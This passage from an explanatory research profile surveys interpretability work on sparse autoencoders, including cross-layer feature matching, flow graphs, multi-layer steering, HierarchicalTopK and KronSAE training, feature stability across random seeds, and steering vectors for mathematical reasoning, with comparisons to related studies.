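Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule. For each target feature, their method picks the candidate whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity, even if another target has already picked it. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
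|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Target 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

One-to-one matching pairs target 1 with candidate 2 so that target 2 can be paired with candidate 1. This gives a total similarity of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, compared with 1.50 if target 1 is paired with candidate 1, its best match. Nearest matching pairs targets 1 and 2 with candidate 1, which makes sense if one earlier feature has split into two. Both methods pair target 3 with candidate 3, although 0.40 is a weak match.

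In a test on layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest matching predicted the later layer's hidden states better than any version of one-to-one matching. But when Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different random seeds, the two rules agreed closely.

The new method also looks for a feature's origin within a layer. It compares the feature with those of three other SAEs, trained on the residual stream before the layer, the output of the attention block and the output of the MLP block. The highest similarity in each place suggests one of four origins:

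| Similarity to earlier residual stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature was already there and passed through |
| High | High | The feature was already there and a block processed it |
| Low | High | A block created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity cannot explain the feature |

The cut-offs for "high" and "low" differ between layers. Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a flow graph, which shows the features most similar to a given feature throughout the model.

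One graph traces a layer 24 feature for particle physics and the standard model back through earlier layers. In the middle layers, its predecessors mostly concern experiments and measurements. At layer 17, the matching feature concerns gauge bosons, particles that carry forces. It has a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 to the previous layer's feature. Laptev and colleagues concluded that the MLP block had added theoretical content to an existing feature.

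Other parts of the graph are less convincing. The layer 7 feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets but only 0.30 to the previous layer's feature. The team called the layer 7 feature "processed", but with a similarity as low as 0.30, the MLP block could equally have created it. At layer 0, the graph reaches a feature described as being about neglect or care in family relationships. The method always returns a closest match, so a long graph can include features that have little to do with the concept.

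A graph can also suggest why steering has unexpected effects. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy had found in 2024 that strongly amplifying a layer 12 feature for London made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. In the flow graph for that feature, the features in earlier layers are mainly about fashion. Laptev and colleagues took this to mean that the London feature had inherited the theme. Laptev's account posted a summary of both papers, *Cross-Layer Feature Alignment and Steering in Large Language Model*, on the forum LessWrong. The summary mentions other possible explanations, including a bad description or an SAE error.

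### Testing where features come from

Laptev and colleagues first checked whether features with similar directions were active together. They took 250 samples each of web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. They picked five random tokens per sample and grouped every feature active at those tokens by which of its closest matches were also active. The groups' cosine similarities differed in most statistical tests, so features with similar directions tended to be active together.

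From about layer 16, more features had an active match only in the residual stream, and after layer 18, fewer had an active match only in the MLP block, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. But the largest group overall had no active match anywhere. The same feature could fall into different groups depending on the text, so a single graph is not enough to determine where a feature comes from.

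The team then tested for cause and effect at layers 6, 12 and 18 by removing a feature's predecessor from the hidden state and checking whether the feature switched off. The experiment covered 13,106 active features from 35 web texts. Removing the closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest.

Features with active predecessors in several places usually switched off only when the team removed all of those predecessors. In many cases, a feature was as likely to stay active without any matched predecessor as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues concluded that their method misses some causes.

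### Steering across several layers

The group used flow graphs to choose features for steering. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten features about physics, built graphs from them and kept the related features whose descriptions fitted the theme. They then gave Gemma the start of a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 0 to 5 on coherence and on how strongly it covered the topic.

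Suppressing features in several layers gave better combined scores than suppressing only the original ten features, and the results depended less on steering strength. Laptev and colleagues suggested that several small changes disturb the hidden state less than one large change. The test used only one theme and one prompt and compared each method's best score, so the advantage may not hold for other topics.

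Amplifying topics had a clearer drawback. Steering several layers together usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent. The team tried anger, mental health, weddings and religion, starting with one layer 12 feature for each. In a small extra test on research methods, the best single layer to steer was layer 5, although all ten starting features came from layer 12 or later. The team had not tuned the settings properly for this test.

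Separately trained SAEs may also work poorly for changing several layers at once, because they encode much of the same information. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained each later SAE only on the part of the hidden state that a linear formula could not predict from an earlier layer. They then replaced the hidden states at four layers of a Pythia model with SAE reconstructions in a single run. With 160 or 320 active features per token, their SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did, but with very few active features they did worse.

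In the impact statement of their flow-graph paper, Laptev, Balagansky and their two co-authors wrote that better control could help developers steer models away from harmful or biased outputs. They also warned that people could use similar techniques to bypass safeguards, but thought this risk called for continued research and open discussion rather than an end to such work.

### Other methods and later tests

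Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, studied the same problem at the same time as SAE Match, but compared when features were active instead of comparing their weights. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and found, for example, that a feature for panic continued almost unchanged from layer 0 to layer 5. They also found combinations of features that resemble logical rules, which pairing features one by one cannot show. For instance, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was active almost only when layer 1 features for the Baltic region and for place names were both active.

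Their results also differ from SAE Match's on where features persist. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers, whereas SAE Match found better matches in Gemma's later layers. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as continuing only if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of a feature in the next layer. Their stricter test and different model could explain the disagreement. They also briefly tried cosine similarity and found it less useful on its own.

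Another option is to avoid matching altogether. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single SAE trained on the residual stream of every layer, so a feature keeps the same number throughout the model. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced as preliminary work at Anthropic, also share one list of features. But they have separate weights for each layer $\ell$:

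$$z = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h}_{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

The encoder combines the hidden states $h_\ell$ from all the layers into one list of activities $z$, and each layer's decoder uses that list to reconstruct that layer's hidden state. A feature can therefore change direction from layer to layer and still count as the same feature. Sharing one list also removes duplicate features that complicate charts of a model's computation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

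Crosscoders may share features across fewer layers than their design suggests. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers and blanked out one layer at a time. On average, each feature's activity depended on only about two layers, although its decoder weights were spread over nearly all eight. Features in their redesigned version depended on roughly twice as many layers.

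Matching by weights has also had mixed results in later tests. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compared both of the group's methods with their own, which describes a feature by the hidden states on which it is most active. A language model judged 100 matches in each setting. These are the percentages that it labelled "similar":

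| Model and layers | SAE Match | Feature Flow | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 55.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 17.2 | 20.4 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 |

The large gap on Gemma should be interpreted cautiously because Cao and colleagues used SAEs trained on MLP outputs for that model. MLP outputs do not carry over from layer to layer as the residual stream does, so there is less reason to expect matching features to keep the same direction. The GPT-2 results are a fairer test, and Feature Flow performed almost as well as the new method on adjacent layers there.

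In the same comparison, chaining between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2 reduced the share of similar pairs to 6.8% for SAE Match and 7.8% for Feature Flow, about a third of what direct matching achieved. This is a problem for flow graphs, which rely on chains to cover long distances.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, asked how many causal links cosine similarity misses. In a small Pythia model, they looked for cases where a residual-stream feature at layer 7 and an MLP feature at layer 8 jointly predicted a residual-stream feature at layer 8. Removing the MLP feature changed the predicted feature's activity by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 of 262,735 cases (14.5%).

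In 88.0% of these strong cases, neither of the two earlier features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to the target. With a cut-off of 0.4, this was still true in 62.1% of them. But when the MLP feature reached 0.7, removing it had a strong effect 70.2% of the time. High similarity is therefore a good sign of a direct causal link, though a link can exist without it.

The shortfall was smaller in the larger Gemma 3 4B, where both similarities were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong cases. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

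## 2025 to 2026: training sparse autoencoders and testing their features

Both matching methods work on already trained SAEs, so they can only be as reliable as the features those SAEs learned. In 2025, Balagansky and his colleagues began changing how SAEs are trained, and in 2026 they tested whether a second training run would produce the same features.

### HierarchicalTopK

Researchers have to choose a TopK SAE's $k$, the number of features it keeps for each token, before training. Lowering $k$ afterwards works badly. If training only scores the sum of 128 features, the strongest few may not form a good approximation on their own. Hundreds of features also become almost inactive when $k$ falls.

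Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained a single SAE for all levels up to a maximum $K$. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, reconstructs the hidden state $h$ from the strongest feature alone, then from the two strongest, and so on up to $K$. The loss is the average of the errors:

$$\hat{h}_j = \sum_{i \in \text{top}_j} z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert h - \hat{h}_j \rVert^2$$

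Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Suppose $K = 3$ and one dictionary has errors of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.19 with one, two and three features, while another has errors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. An ordinary TopK loss uses only the error with three features, so the first dictionary has the lower loss, 0.19 against 0.20. The hierarchical loss averages all three errors, so the second has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.56.

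Each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more term, so a running sum produces all of them in one pass. With $K = 128$, a simple implementation still needed 19.8 GiB of memory, against 2.9 GiB for ordinary TopK. The team wrote GPU code that removed the extra memory use and ran slightly faster than OpenAI's TopK code.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 65,536 features. One HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K = 128$ did about as well as separate TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained for particular sparsity levels. With 64 active features, explained variance was 0.857 for HierarchicalTopK, 0.855 for BatchTopK and 0.858 for TopK. The benefit at that level is needing only one SAE instead of several, rather than better accuracy.

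When only the strongest features were kept, the method explained clearly more of the variance than a TopK SAE trained with $k = 128$. It explained 0.457 of the variance with one feature and 0.542 with two, compared with 0.350 and 0.442 for the TopK SAE.

The team also had a language model use each feature's description to predict which texts would activate that feature. No people checked the descriptions. On this test, HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same with 128 active features as with 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for 128 scored lower than those trained for 32.

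The results were weaker on Qwen 2.5 7B, where HierarchicalTopK fell behind the other designs at 128 active features. Balagansky and colleagues suggested adjusting which levels the loss includes. On Gemma, using every eighth level worked as well as using all of them.

### A cheaper encoder and new domains

An ordinary SAE encoder computes each feature's activity separately, although many features tend to be active together. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) built this tendency into the encoder. Balagansky is the last of five authors on the paper, which was earlier titled *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*.

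Their design, KronSAE, divides the dictionary into groups. Each group has two short lists of detectors, $u$ and $v$, and every feature combines one detector from each list:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two lists of four detectors produce 16 features, so a dictionary of 16,384 features needs only 8,192 detectors. In the team's tests, KronSAE cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of explained variance. Its features also had better interpretability scores than those of TopK SAEs. The detectors were harder to interpret than the features, and some responded to several unrelated things.

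General-purpose SAEs can also miss concepts that were rare in their training text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) left the existing SAE unchanged and trained a small second one to predict its errors on specialised text. Adding the two outputs gives the final reconstruction:

$$\hat{h}_{\text{total}} = \hat{h} + \hat{e}, \qquad \hat{e} \approx h - \hat{h}$$

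The second SAE had 1,024 features, about five of them active per token. On Russian text, it raised explained variance from 0.455 to 0.725 for a Qwen model and from 0.657 to 0.713 for a Llama model. Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on United Nations debates, by contrast, reduced explained variance on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

A simpler alternative was nearly as good. Adding 1,024 randomly initialized features to the old SAE and training only those gave the same explained variance on the debates (0.774) and slightly less on general text (0.716 instead of 0.719), with slightly more active features.

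SAEs learn from hidden states, which take up a lot of space when researchers save them for training. In a newer paper, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found that once the training data includes a certain variety of hidden states, adding new ones helps little. Training repeatedly on a smaller stored set preserved both reconstruction and interpretability.

### Different seeds, different features

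In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. This is evidence against the idea that SAEs reveal a language model's one true set of features, because SAEs trained on the same data should then find the same ones.

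The overlap was 42% for smaller SAEs on a Pythia model. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched features had good descriptions, so a single SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

Paulo and Belrose also think that the good matches SAE Match found probably depended on the SAEs sharing a random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had told them that it used the same seed for all the Gemma 2 SAEs on which Balagansky and his co-authors tested the method.

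Other work is more optimistic about reproducibility. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a consistency score of about 0.80 with carefully designed TopK SAEs. This score averages the similarity of all matched pairs, so it can be high even if a sizeable minority of features have no close partner. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* explains the instability theoretically and describes a modified TopK SAE that is more stable and has a lower reconstruction error.

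### Measuring stability

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All 96 saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, the team calculated the share of the other $N = 95$ SAEs that contained a similar feature:

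$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The expression in braces is 1 if SAE $k$ has a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of feature $i$, and 0 otherwise. A feature is "stable" if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs. It is "unstable" if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it reappears in at most four. Most features had a $\hat{p}_i$ near 0 or 1, and the average was about 0.75.

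Stability depended strongly on the type of SAE. These are results for GPT-2 at similar sparsity levels:

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

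HierarchicalTopK therefore had an unplanned benefit, but on this model it reconstructed the hidden states slightly worse than TopK. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable.

### What unstable features do

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

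Unstable features mostly detect spelling and punctuation, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often detect phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. In a test on 100 features, GPT-5 told the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

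The team then repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the remaining features still had descriptions that scored well. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that scoring automatic descriptions does not. In the abstract published with ICML, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a practical check on whether SAE features are faithful to the model.

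### Two sets of axes for one plane

A feature can fail to reappear even when a second SAE has captured the same information. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a map by distances east and north, and another by distances northeast and northwest. A point 1 km east and 3 km north is also about 2.83 km northeast plus 1.41 km northwest. Either pair of axes is enough to describe any point on the map exactly, but the two pairs have no axis in common.

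On the map, the closest axes have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which just passes the 0.7 cut-off. With more dimensions, the similarity can be lower. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can cover the same space with no similarity above 0.5, so none of the axes would count as having reappeared under the team's definition.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. By a measure called effective rank, unstable features occupied about 59–65% of those dimensions, while equally large sets of stable features occupied about 80%. The main directions occupied by one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as its own. Two unrelated regions that each fill most of the available dimensions would also overlap considerably, so this match is less striking than it would be for a single plane.

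An artificial example showed that this could produce unstable features. The team made up 100 "true" features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial hidden state was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained on these sums recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane much better than chance.

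The experiment shows that crowding into a small region is enough to make features unstable. The team acknowledges that some unstable features in real language models may arise in other ways.

### Pooling features across seeds

The group also used the repeated training runs to build a more stable SAE. They collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE that started from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights.

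On a standard set of SAE tests, the pooled SAE's interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. The SAE also did slightly better on one other test and slightly worse on two. The main drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs to obtain one. Some features also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

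### What this means for matching features

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. They do not discuss what this means for flow graphs, but a concept may persist even when its feature has no match, because the SAEs at the two layers may represent the same region with different axes. Comparing groups of features could reveal continuity that comparing single features misses. A link that reappears when the SAEs are retrained with different seeds would also be more convincing than one found with a single pair of SAEs.

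Seed dependence probably does not explain why SAE Match did so badly in Gemma's early layers. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, only 4.2% of features were unstable in SAEs of a similar size, and 65.3% were stable.

### Steering vectors for reasoning

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model's mathematical reasoning, but it is unclear whether this training teaches new skills or draws out existing ones. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested this by training only steering vectors, one per layer. The model generated several solutions to each problem, and training adjusted the vectors to make correct ones more likely.

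The paper's first version, from May 2025, gave mixed results. These are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and MATH, a harder set, after training on problems from the same set:

| Model | Test | Before training | Steering vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
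| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The later EMNLP version, in which Sinii and colleagues reported that the vectors matched full training, covers a range of models.

The team concluded that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens skills the model already has. This conclusion relies on their assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. The scores before training may also understate what the models could do, because answers counted only if they were in a particular format. Some of the rise from 0.6% to 73.8% could come from learning that format.

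In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied how the vectors work by training a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a vector at the last layer alone achieved more than half of the gain from full training. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

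The vector at the second-to-last layer did more. In the Qwen model, it worked mainly through the final MLP block and hardly affected which tokens the attention block attended to. It made words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", as well as line breaks and the symbols that start comments in Python code.

Vectors sometimes worked in related models. In the instruction-following version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, vectors trained on the base model produced 94% of the gain from the version's own vectors. But vectors from the 7B mathematics model made the 7B instruction-following model worse. The fact that a single opening word worked supports the idea that the models already had much of the ability, but it also shows that part of the measured gain in "reasoning" can come from a very shallow change.

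In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors also reproduced much of the effect of reinforcement learning in image generators. Vectors fitted to imitate six models tuned this way recovered 90.0–96.3% of the generators' gains in reward.

### Other models

In a standard transformer, each layer reads only the hidden states that the previous layer passes on. Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) argued in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* that this forces too much information into one list of numbers. Their design, LIMe, lets attention in later layers read a learned mixture of the keys and values from all earlier layers, without lengthening the hidden state. It predicted text better for the same amount of computation and made large gains on artificial reasoning tasks.

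The group has also applied SAEs to a text-to-speech model, CosyVoice3-0.5B. Koriagin and colleagues used the same Gemini model to describe the features and to score the descriptions. They warn that any consistent mistake by Gemini would inflate the scores, and that their results may not apply to larger models. Each CosyVoice3 speech token lasts 40 milliseconds, so the features cannot show exactly when within that time a sound begins.

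In the 2026 work on trust-region distillation, a teacher model helps a student write its early practice answers. Plyusov and colleagues note that both models must be loaded together during this warm-up period and that the teacher has to generate text token by token, which can be slower than having it check finished answers in batches. This overhead ends with the warm-up. The researchers do not claim that the same warm-up schedules would suit other subjects or other pairs of models.

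### Public statements

No known talk or post gives Balagansky's own views on interpretability or AI safety, though some may exist. The research interests section of his Hugging Face profile reads "None yet". His known views come from papers he co-wrote. In the KronSAE paper, for example, Kurochkin and colleagues describe interpreting hidden states as a central challenge for making AI systems transparent and controllable.
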